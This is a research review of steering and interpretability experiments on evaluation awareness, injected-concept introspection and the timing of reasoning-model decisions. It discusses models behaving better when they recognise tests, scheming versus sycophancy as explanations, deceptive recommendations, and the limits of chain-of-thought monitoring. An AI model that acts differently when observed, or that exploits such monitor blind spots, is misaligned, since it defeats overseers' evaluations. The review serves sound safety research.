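Safety tests are useful only if the model would behave similarly when nobody is testing it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens this assumption because the model may behave better for the test. In a 2026 system card, a document that developers publish alongside a model, Anthropic reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of the model's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites this case, in which the model mentioned being tested so often that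 the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

Researchers can use steering to reduce the model's awareness of being tested, then repeat the test. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on noticing the test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown almost no misalignment in tests, but suppressing activations related to evaluation awareness increased its misbehaviour.

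This inference depends on what else the vector does. If it also weakens refusal or general caution, misbehaviour would increase even in a model unaware of the test. The choice of layers, tokens and strength can determine how large these side effects are. Adding a random vector of the same length at the same site would reveal general damage, but not whether the original vector also reduces caution. To check that, the developer could apply the original vector to conversations the model already treats as real. There is little test awareness to remove in those conversations, so if the model behaves worse there too, the vector must be changing something else.

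### Reading awareness and making the model mention it

Hua, Qin and colleagues showed in 2025 that steering can make an evaluation-aware model act more as if people were really using it. To build their probe, they started with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. Heidari and colleagues reused these pairs with six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. At each layer, they averaged the difference in activations between the paired prompts at the last token.

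At the best layer, the resulting direction separated benchmark questions from real users' requests with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Which layers worked depended on which tokens' activations were used. In Nemotron3-49B, using only the last token gave an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and roughly chance afterwards. Averaging over all tokens also separated the two kinds of prompt in the middle layers. Someone who used only the last token would have concluded that this model loses the distinction after the earliest layers.

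The models rarely mentioned being tested. An AI judge gave at least 93.9% of each model's answers a score of 0 on a scale from 0 to 3. The probe's output on a prompt poorly predicted whether the answer would mention a test, with rank correlations below 0.19 in every model and layer.

That limit sounds damning, but the correlation couldn't have been very high. If a share $p$ of answers mention a test and the others don't, even a probe that ranks every such answer above all the rest reaches a rank correlation of only

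$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

This is about 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most ($p = 0.061$) and 0.07 for the one that mentioned them least ($p = 0.0017$). The comparison with random directions is better evidence. In four of the six models, the probe's highest correlation over all layers was lower than that of random directions.

Steering along the same direction nevertheless changed what models wrote. Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models towards "evaluator", one layer at a time. The average score rose by up to 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and some settings produced empty answers. The steering was strong, since at full strength the added vector was as long as a typical activation at that layer.

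Steering in the opposite direction did not reliably lower the score, but the score was already close to zero. This is a problem for developers, who want to reduce awareness. An experiment on prompts where the model rarely mentions a test can show that a vector increases awareness, but can barely detect a decrease. A model can also stop mentioning the test while still recognising it.

### One layer or three

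Steering a single layer may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. Steering one layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.017 in Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B. Steering layers 4, 9 and 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct together lowered it from 0.676 to 0.552, about seven times the largest single-layer change in the other models. A random vector of the same strength at the same three layers changed it by 0.009.

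Nayan and colleagues conclude that the intervention has to cover several layers to have a causal effect. However, the single-layer and three-layer results come from different models, and Llama might also have responded to steering at one layer. The total steering strength differs too, since the single-layer test went up to 1.2, while three layers at 0.8 add up to 2.4 if the vectors have similar lengths. Steering each of the three Llama layers alone, once at 0.8 and once at 2.4, would separate these explanations. It would also help to know how much the AUROC varies without steering, because the same Llama model scores 0.644 in the paper's main comparison of models, a difference of 0.032 with no intervention.

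The full results for Llama are less tidy than the headline:

| Condition | AUROC | Tests labelled as tests | Real conversations labelled as tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 0.676 | 78.7% | 67.1% |
| learned vector added | 0.552 | 85.2% | 82.8% |
| random vector added | 0.685 | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| learned vector subtracted | 0.601 | 51.8% | 46.3% |
| random vector subtracted | 0.608 | 84.9% | 78.6% |

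When Nayan and colleagues subtracted the vectors, the random one lowered the AUROC almost as much as the learned one. By this measure, the effect is specific to the learned vector only when the vector is added. But subtracting the learned vector made the model label far fewer conversations as tests, while subtracting the random one made it label more of them as tests.

The labels also show that the AUROC fell to 0.552 because the model called nearly everything a test when the vector was added, not because it started to treat tests as real use. This is the opposite of what a developer wants. Subtracting the vector is closer to the developer's aim, even though it lowers the AUROC less. Adding the vector increased "evaluation awareness" if the term means suspecting a test, but decreased it if the term means telling tests from real use.

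Steering Llama towards "evaluation" with the same vector unexpectedly increased the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while the random vector lowered it by 2.5. But when Nayan and colleagues wrote in the prompt that a grader would assess the response, compliance with harmful requests fell by 4.8 points on average across 35 models. The averages may hide differences between models that explain these opposite effects, but the vector may also represent something other than being tested.

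Benchmark format is one candidate. This Llama model's AUROC for spotting tests fell from 0.644 to 0.491 on prompts that varied format and purpose independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions. The model seems to have been mostly recognising the format of tests. A vector that disrupts this recognition would change the model's labels without changing any belief about who is asking.

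### Sycophancy features and scheming features

Researchers also use steering to support claims about why a model behaves differently under observation. The model might be scheming, which means hiding its real aims to avoid detection or retraining, or it might be trying to please the researchers. Baek and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on layer 11 of GPT-OSS-20B to look for features that correspond to each explanation.

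They had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, write six groups of five test prompts and picked the features most active on each group. Three groups concerned sycophancy, with questions such as what evaluators would want and how they would rate an answer. The other three concerned scheming, with questions such as what happens if the model is caught and whether its goals are safe. The test used programming questions, each paired with a paragraph in the style of either an AI researcher or an ordinary user. The system prompt told the model to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, if it suspected an evaluation. They measured evaluation awareness as the F1 score for identifying researcher-style prompts by the presence of type hints.

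Steering with the sycophancy features raised this score about as much as steering with the scheming features. An experimenter who had tested only the scheming features could have reported that activating scheming makes the model more alert to evaluation, and taken this as evidence that the alertness serves scheming. Together, the two results favour neither scheming nor sycophancy as the explanation for the alertness. Baek and colleagues say that their results do not rule out scheming.

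The overlap may come from how the features were selected. Sycophancy and scheming both involve an observer, who might rate the model in one case and catch it in the other. If both groups contain features for being watched, steering with either will make the model more sensitive to signs of a test, even if neither sycophancy nor scheming is involved. Steering with features for an unrelated topic, at the same layer and strength, would show how much of the increase comes from steering itself.

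Baek and colleagues found other evidence of a link with sycophancy. Training on sycophantic answers made three of four models significantly better at detecting the researcher style. In earlier recordings of a model that complied with harmful requests when it believed it was under observation, features related to ratings differed most between observed and unobserved conversations. This difference is weak evidence, because their average activity was 0.07 (standard error 0.03) under observation and 0.04 (standard error 0.02) otherwise.

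The steering result also covers only the layer that the autoencoder reads. Sycophancy and scheming could be hard to tell apart there but have different effects at a later layer, or at the tokens where the model decides what to do. Finding such a difference would require a task on which the two explanations predict different behaviour, much as the reply inversion test did for harmfulness and refusal. For example, researchers could tell the model that they hope to see it misbehave and that any misbehaviour will lead to retraining. Sycophancy should then make the model misbehave more, while scheming to protect its goals should make it misbehave less. If the two sets of features had these opposite effects, there would be some support for their names.

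## Reports of injected concepts: the layer, the token and the moment of injection

A developer who steers a model to make it less aware of a test would also want to know whether the model can detect the steering. Researchers study this with concept injection, in which they steer a model with a concept vector and ask whether it notices anything. The moment of injection matters especially because it determines what a correct answer is evidence of.

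Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran the experiment on Claude models. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and will do so on half the trials. The model replies "Ok", and the researcher then writes "Trial 1" and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words. The injection begins at the newline before "Trial 1" and continues through the whole answer.

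Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when it was injected at the best strength, about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 control trials, so its false-positive rate is probably below 3%. Lindsey injected each vector at the layer it came from, so the peak at two thirds may partly reflect where the model represents concepts best, not only where it detects them best.

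### Before the word or after it

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it wrote the concept. Steering makes a model write about the concept, and once an irrelevant word appears in its text, the model can infer that something is wrong, as any reader could. It can't make that inference before writing the word, so an earlier report must depend on some internal route from the injection to the answer.

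Injections at late layers often fail this test. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, began to describe its normal mental state, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. A researcher who scored only the finished answer would have counted this trial as introspection. A late injection leaves few layers to process the injection, but once the model has written the resulting word, every layer can process that word.

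However, the order of the words supports only the "yes", because the injection is still running when the model names the concept, and ordinary steering could supply the name. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a test of this in Qwen3-235B, in which the injection stopped at the last token of the user's turn. The model then mentioned the concept far less often, but detection did not depend on continued steering in this way.

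Their other results also distinguish detecting an injection from naming the concept. With the injection running throughout, Qwen reported an injection most often when they injected at layer 30 (53.9%), but named the concept correctly most often at layer 70 (13.9%). Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whatever concept they had injected. Wrong guesses also came earlier in the answer than correct ones, as expected if steering takes a few tokens to override the model's default guess. Lindsey likewise finds the naming unsurprising and considers the detection the interesting part.

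### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey's second test also depends on when the concept is injected. The model reads a sentence and is asked what word comes to mind, but the researcher fills in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, the researcher asks whether the model meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally calls the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the filled-in word, the model more often accepted the word as intended. To control for the effect of injecting any vector at all, Lindsey also injected a different concept at the same tokens.

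| Injected concept | Injected tokens | Does the model disown the word less often? |
|---|---|---|
| the filled-in word | the sentence, before the word | yes |
| the filled-in word | the follow-up question, after the word | no |

Only the position changes between these two rows, so this is one of the cleaner comparisons of timing. If the injection merely made "bread" seem a reasonable thing to say, it should also have worked during the follow-up question. The model seems instead to use activations from before the word, which Lindsey describes as the model's prior intentions. A weaker reading is that the model checks whether the word fits anything that was active while it read the sentence, even if it never planned to say the word.

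The best layer for this test was slightly past the middle of the model. The layer two thirds of the way through, which worked best for detecting injected thoughts in the first experiment, had no effect. Testing only that layer would have suggested that the model lacks this ability.

### Injections that end before the answer

In three other designs, the injection stops before the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector into layers 21 to 42 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processed an earlier exchange whose text was fixed. They removed the vector before asking about the injection, so the model could detect it only through the keys and values cached from that exchange.

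With a plain question, injecting a concept raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also converted intermediate activations directly into word probabilities and found that "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Researchers who relied on a null result from the model's answers alone would have missed this earlier signal.

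Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected a vector into one of ten sentences and tested whether Llama-3.1-8B could identify which one. Accuracy reached 88%, compared with 10% by chance, when the vector was injected at layer 2, but fell to chance or below when it was injected at layer 11 or later.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, narrowed the injection to one token. The prompt lists ten labelled words, and the model must give the label of the altered one or answer "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model has written nothing from which it could infer the injection. The table averages over six sets of labels:

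| Model | Names the right position | Says "none" when nothing was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These rates are for the 300 concepts that the models located best, which Zou and colleagues selected by screening the vocabulary. Llama's rate is also less impressive than it looks, because the model outputs a position in 37% of trials with no injection.

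The best layer for injecting was 0 in Llama and Gemma and 3 in Qwen, much earlier than in Lindsey's experiments, where it was about two thirds of the way through the model. The models differ, but the choice of which tokens to inject could explain much of the gap. In Lindsey's design, the tokens of the answer receive the vector directly, so an injection in a late layer can still affect the report. If only an earlier token receives the vector, attention must first carry information about it to the end of the prompt, and further layers must turn that information into a label.

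Hahami and colleagues followed this process after injecting at layer 2, with five sentences to choose from. In layer 3, all 32 attention heads already shifted their attention most towards the correct sentence. Yet the label they read from the last token was correct only 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. An injection at layer 20 comes after most of the layers that carry out this process. They add that later layers gradually cancel the disturbance. This can't explain why late injections fail, because a late injection passes through fewer layers.

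Moving the injection by even a few layers can change the result. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) ran a nine-sentence version of the experiment on OLMo 3 32B. At the same relative strength, the model identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time with injection at layer 0 and 37.7% at layer 6.

### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that produce the report by patching head outputs at the last prompt token between runs with and without an injection. In each model, a set of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, affects whether the model reports any position. One or two router heads in a later layer affect which position it reports.

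| Share of "none" answers | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| run with an injection | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| gate heads set to their values without injection | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| the same, with router outputs supplied from an injected run | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |

In the last row, the models mostly keep answering "none" even when the router heads supply a position. To separate the two roles further, Zou and colleagues started from a run without an injection. They patched in gate outputs from a run with an injection at one position and router outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router's position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's position in 3% to 5%. The two roles aren't fully separate, because changing the router outputs also has some effect on how often the models report a position.

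The injection makes the router heads attend more to the token just after the injected one, not to the injected token. When Zou and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the token after a different candidate, Qwen named that candidate in 63% of trials and Llama in 70%. Gemma did so in 36%, and still named the injected position in 28%. Researchers who looked for the source of the report only at the injected token would therefore have missed the token these heads attend to.

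The layout of the prompt may explain this. Each candidate is a different word, but the token after it is nearly always "TOKEN", which introduces the next label. A disturbance may be easier to recognise on a word that otherwise stays the same. Varying the separators would test this.

### Seen or thought

Models that take images can also wrongly report an injected concept as something in the picture. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma-3-27B a plain gray image and asked it, in order, what main object it saw, whether a thought had been injected, and what the thought was. They usually started the injection at the tokens that open the model's answer. For comparison, they also started it at the blank line before the question, as Lindsey had done, so that it covered about 60 more tokens.

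| Layer | Injection starts at | Reports an injection | Names the concept only as a thought | Reports the concept as seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | the answer | 48.7% | 8.0% | 24.7% |
| 33 | the question | 52.7% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 37 | the answer | 44.7% | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| 37 | the question | 34.7% | 28.0% | 6.0% |

At layer 37, starting the injection earlier cut the share of concepts the model reported as seen from 22.7% to 6.0% (from 34 of 150 concepts to 9). Starting earlier also increases the dose, because more tokens receive the injection, but the larger dose probably didn't cause the drop. When the injection started at the answer, doubling its strength raised the share to 51%, which suggests that a larger dose increases such reports. At layer 33, starting earlier more than doubled the rate at which the model named thoughts correctly, but at layer 37 it slightly lowered that rate.

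Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues use the comparison to check whether their conclusions depend on placement, and their main ones don't. With either starting point, Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the six models tested that named concepts more often when asked about injected thoughts than under steering alone. But the two designs give quite different rates of the model confusing thoughts with images.

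The order of the questions mattered even more. When the prompt asked about the injection before the visible object, correct reports at layer 37 fell from 34.7% to zero. Forcing the model to write up to 11 injected tokens first left the rate at 0.7%, so a shortage of these tokens does not explain the drop. Adding a vector at layer 45 that promotes reporting raised correct reports to 38.7% on concepts not used to compute the vector, so the concept had evidently been available even though the model had not reported it.

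When the researchers added concept vectors computed from pictures to the image tokens at layer 21, the model reported seeing the object in 47% to 49% of trials and reported an injection in at most 2%. When they added strong random vectors at the same tokens, the model reported an injection in up to 46% of trials and never reported the object. They also repeated the test in which a word is filled in as the model's answer, this time asking for the main object in a picture. The model rejected the wrong word almost every time, even when they had injected the matching concept beforehand. This is a weak test of Lindsey's result, because the picture shows the right answer, whereas a question about what word comes to mind has no right answer.

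### A general shift towards "yes"

An injection might make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami and colleagues found this effect when they asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it detected a thought injected into one sentence. With the strongest injection at layer 0, the score for "yes" rose by 3.19 relative to "no". It rose by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so the general shift toward "yes" explains the model's apparent detection without introspection.

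Lindsey had run a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. But Hahami and colleagues measured scores instead of counting answers as Lindsey did, and scores can reveal a shift too small to change the answer. Their Llama model started with "no" ahead by 3.96 on the detection question, so even a rise of 3.19 would usually have left the answer at "no". In principle, the same shift could change the answer to a question about injected thoughts, where a model may be less certain, without changing the answer to a question about breathing underwater.

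Lederman and Mahowald therefore used control questions closer to the original. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At layer 30 and high strength, where it did distinguish the two, it still claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. At layers where Qwen made this distinction, the question about its own injected thoughts always got more "yes" answers than these controls, so some of the effect remains. A researcher who chose a different layer and ran only the factual controls could have mistaken a bias specific to the prompt for introspection.

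In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-wrote, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found evidence against a single "yes" direction. They injected the difference between two concept vectors into Gemma-3-27B, then the same difference reversed. If detection depended only on how far a vector points towards "yes", at most one of the two should trigger it. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs of concepts that the model detects well.

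Researchers have traced detection to features in the layers just after the injection. These features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that make the model answer "no" by default. Removing the refusal direction raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. A trained tendency to deny inner states may therefore explain much of the usual failure to report an injection.

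### A detector for anything unusual

Asking which sentence or token was altered avoids the problem with "yes", but a model could answer correctly by detecting any irregularity. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that models detect injections, but ask whether a model represents its own state as unusual or is merely sensitive to something irregular, which it then reports. Lindsey also considers anomaly detection a possible mechanism, though it would have to use the prompt to determine what is normal.

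Rubin and colleagues show that locating an altered sentence may require little from the model. A probe on the last token of an untrained network identified the sentence 37.2% of the time, against about 11% by chance, so the architecture alone carries some information about the location forward. The model needs training to report that location. After it had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, but the model's own answers were at chance.

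Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change, is produced by an internal route, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. They also argue that the mechanism isn't a general anomaly detector, because the models almost never named the correct position when given random vectors of the same size. Accuracy was 0.8% in Qwen, 6.7% in Llama and 0% in Gemma.

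That comparison is biased towards concepts, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 that worked best but did not select the random vectors. By contrast, the model in Rubin and colleagues' experiment located most random vectors. Half of the injections used them, so an overall accuracy of 89.6% means that the model located at least 79% of them. However, the prompt offered no "none" option. A model may be able to locate a random vector that is not enough to make it report an injection, which would fit the separation between gate and router heads. Giving one model the same random vectors with and without the "none" option would test this.

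If the anomaly explanation is right, an injected concept should also be harder to detect when it already fits the context. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues came close to testing this by injecting the concept that the image showed. At layer 33, Gemma reported the concept as both seen and injected in 9% to 13% of trials. When the image showed an unrelated object, Gemma named the injected concept as a thought in 8.7% of trials. A model that detects mismatches should have done better with the unrelated object, but the rates are too low for this comparison to rule out mismatch detection.

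## Reasoning models: interventions before, during and after the written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers hope to monitor such models by reading the chain, which is most useful if the chain reflects how the model reaches its answer. Researchers can test this by intervening before the model has written any reasoning, while it is writing, or when a model reads a finished chain. Depending on when they intervened, they have concluded that a model's answer is set before it starts reasoning, is set partway through, or is taken from the last line of the chain.

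### Before the first word

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model has already decided to call an external tool when it starts to reason about the question. The researchers trained probes on activations from just before the first reasoning token in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. On two benchmarks, the probes predicted the final choice with an AUROC above 0.90 for all four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.95 for three.

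This result could reflect whether a suitable tool exists rather than an early decision. In both benchmarks, the tools in the prompt often do not fit the request, and in one the list of tools can be empty. A probe that detects whether a suitable tool exists could predict the choice even if the model has not made it yet.

They therefore also steered the models, using the average difference between activations that preceded a tool call and those that did not. The table gives the share of choices that changed at the highest steering strength, with 100 examples per direction. The figures in brackets are for Qwen with its reasoning switched off.

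| Model and benchmark | Call changed to no call | No call changed to call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% (18%) | 62% (29%) |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% (20%) | 53% (27%) |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The range in the abstract is 7% to 79%, though one of the weaker settings changed only 3%. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no choices, so the effect seems specific to the direction.

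The vector comes from before the reasoning, but Esakkiraja and colleagues added it while the model processed the prompt and then at every decoding step. This shows that the direction influences the choice, but not that the model had made the choice before it began to write. The figures in brackets suggest that it had not. If the choice were settled by the end of the prompt, a stretch of steered reasoning should add little, but in three of the four comparisons it about doubled the effect or more. The larger amount of steering could also explain this. Steering only the prompt in one run and only the reasoning in another would be a better test.

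The steered chains often justified the new choice. When a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, the unsteered model declined. The steered model reasoned that the user might want that tool and set the volume to 100. A monitor should not take such an argument as the cause of the action. But a reader could still see from this chain that the tool does not play music, so the chain was useful for checking the action.

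### Stopping the chain after each sentence

To find out when an answer forms during reasoning, researchers can cut the chain short and demand an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence. They closed the reasoning section, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in its most likely answer after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

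$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

If confidence is 0.10 before any reasoning and 0.15, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90 after each of the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises most. Real chains often have a jump like this. In gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark.

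Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no influence on the answer. As a further test, they altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains by up to 5 and counted how often the answer stayed the same:

| Numbers altered | Before the boundary, later text deleted | After the boundary, earlier text intact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
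| 50% | 27% | 72% |

This comparison is uneven because the model can still use an intact first half in the last column, but has no intact second half in the middle column. The matching test would alter the early numbers and leave the later text in place. We would expect many answers to stay the same, because the later text often repeats the result. The later text still has some influence even though the model can do without it, since altering half its numbers changed 28% of the answers in the last column.

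Text after the boundary often contains phrases of doubt and rechecking, which are hard for a monitor to interpret. They may be empty, but a real check that finds no mistake would also leave the answer and the model's confidence unchanged. The only way to tell the two apart is to plant a mistake and see whether the model catches it.

### Tool choices and sums

The first study seems to find decisions before the reasoning, and the second finds them partway through it. The results differ partly because the studies included different problems. Scalena and colleagues dropped every problem that the model answered correctly without reasoning and every problem where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This makes sense for studying what reasoning contributes, but it removes many cases in which an early decision could have appeared.

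The results also depend on the task. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same forced stopping to four kinds of task and kept the easy problems. The table gives the share of questions whose forced answer was the same at every point, from before the first sentence to the end of the chain.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
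|---|---|---|
| choosing a tool | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| multiple choice | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| writing a search query | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| numeric answer | 19.4% | 9.9% |

The same model can settle nearly all its tool choices before it writes any reasoning, but very few of its calculations. Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changes on only 32% of questions after smoothing out brief fluctuations, but that average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. A benchmark of numeric problems would have given a higher figure and suggested a different conclusion from the one in the paper's title.

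The two studies also used different tool tasks: Datta and colleagues tested which tool a model chose, while Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether it used one at all. In the second task, the probe's predictions before and at the end of the reasoning agreed a little over 80% of the time, so the reasoning could matter more there. Steering may also change a choice that ordinary reasoning rarely changes.

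Forced stopping is itself an intervention, because it puts the model in a position it would not have reached by itself and measures what it would answer there. When there are few possible answers, agreement between the early and final answers is weaker evidence that the model had already decided. A quick guess from a short list of tools can easily match the final choice, whereas a guess at a three-digit sum almost never will. A monitor that stops a chain early can detect which answer is currently most likely, but not whether the model would have reconsidered.

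### One step or every step

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, varied the decoding step at which they steered Llama-3.1-8B. When told to answer school mathematics problems from GSM8K without explanation, the model got 24.5% right. Boosting a single sparse autoencoder feature at the first decoding step raised its accuracy to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it reached when asked to reason step by step.

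The same boost had much less effect at later steps. The gain from boosting one feature dropped sharply after the first step and soon nearly vanished, while the gain from boosting ten faded more gradually. He et al. suggest that an early edit leaves the model more opportunity to compute, while a late one may come after the answer is fixed.

This experiment shows when steering can push the model into reasoning, not when a reasoning model settles on its answer. Without steering, the model's answers averaged 17 tokens and some ended after about three, so at later steps there was often little or nothing left to steer. The first-step edit also changed the most likely first word from a number or a dollar sign to "Let", a common opening for a worked solution. In the decaying steering described earlier, supplying the first word gave almost as much gain as the vector. Starting the unsteered answer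 with "Let" would show whether the same is true here.

Suppressing features gives some evidence that they matter beyond the first word. He et al. removed the contributions of 25 such features from Qwen3-4B while it reasoned step by step. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, but the chains became slightly longer, so a monitor that checked only their length would have missed the damage. Because the features were suppressed throughout the prompt and the answer, the result does not show which steps depend on them.

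The number of decoding steps that receive an intervention also matters in *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave several open models dilemmas with an honest and a deceptive option, such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a colleague's work. The models recommended honesty more often after reasoning. The researchers then added random noise to the activations at one layer, starting at the last prompt token and continuing at every decoding step. This changed deceptive recommendations to honest ones far more often than the reverse. When they added noise only once, just before the answer, it had no significant effect except in one model on one of the two datasets.

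Yuan and colleagues suggest that repeated noise accumulates until the model leaves an unstable deceptive state. But the models given a single dose of noise also did no reasoning, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether one dose is enough. Sampling a new chain of reasoning without noise also reversed many deceptive recommendations, so repeated noise might work by changing an early word, after which the model writes a different chain. One could test this by adding noise once at the start and then letting the model reason, or by adding it at every step while keeping the text fixed.

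The study also found that when the prompt asked the model to deliberate, but the model was forced to answer before writing any reasoning, its answer had often already switched to the honest option. Comparing a direct answer with one given after reasoning therefore mixes the effect of the instruction to deliberate with the effect of the written reasoning.

### Reading a finished chain

Many researchers study chains of thought by corrupting part of a finished chain, giving it back to the model and measuring how much accuracy falls. They take a large fall as a sign that the corrupted steps were important. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows how the format of the chain can produce such a fall. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B problems from GSM8K with worked solutions, and corrupted a third of the solution at a time by changing numbers and swapping operations. The solutions normally end with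 a line such as "The answer is 24".

| Corrupted part | Accuracy with the answer line | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| first third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

The original experiment mostly measured where the solution states its answer. With the answer line in place, corrupting the end of the solution lowers the score by 76 points and corrupting any other part does not lower it, so only the last steps seem to matter. Without that line, corrupting the end lowers the score by 4 points, and the middle becomes the most sensitive part.

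In another experiment, Garcia varied the reasoning and the final answer line separately. Qwen 2.5-3B answered correctly 95% of the time when the reasoning was wrong but the answer line was correct, and only 40% of the time when the reasoning was correct but the answer line was wrong. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when it was the last step, but in 2% when it appeared in a header before the question.

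These results don't show that the model knows the answer before it writes the chain. Garcia also let the 3B model write its own chains and stopped it after each step. Accuracy was 2% after the first step, 14% after the second, 27% after the third and 56% at the end. Of the answers that ended up correct, 3.5% were already correct after one step in the 3B model and 4.1% in the 7B model. The claim that models settle fewer than 5% of answers early is based on these two figures, which cover only the first step. By the third step, the 3B model's accuracy was already about half its final level.

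The 3B model thus builds up an answer as it writes but relies on the last line when it reads a completed solution. It follows a wrong last line in 69% of cases when the solution is its own and in 63% when others wrote it. Studies that corrupt finished chains therefore provide evidence about how models read, but possibly little about how they reason.

Garcia proposes three controls for such studies:

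- Ask the question without the chain. If the model does as well without it, then its robustness to corruption says nothing about the chain. Here accuracy without the chain was only 6%.
- Record where the chain states the answer. If it is always in the same place, repeat the test with that statement removed.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all the results.

The second control needs care because the text that replaces the answer line can have its own effects. When Garcia replaced the line with a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the answer with the wrong sign in 94 of 100 cases. A more neutral sentence fixed most of the sign errors, but accuracy was still only 27%, compared with 61% for the original format. Corrupting the last third of the steps then raised accuracy by 12 points, which makes no sense as a measure of their importance. Testing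 several replacements would help show which effects come from the missing answer.

The problem largely disappears in the biggest model Garcia tested. Qwen 2.5-32B followed a wrong last line in 1% of cases and answered correctly in 94%. The 7B model followed it in 59% of cases in the matching version of the test, and in 100% in another version. With the answer line removed, the 32B model solved all 100 problems, and corrupting any third of the reasoning lowered accuracy by at most 2 points.

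Garcia infers that the larger model takes its answer from the intermediate steps. The answer clearly does not depend on the last line, but it did not seem to depend on any particular third of the steps either. The model may have compensated for the errors by using the question and the intact steps, in which case the test cannot show which steps it normally uses.

### Editing the text or the activations

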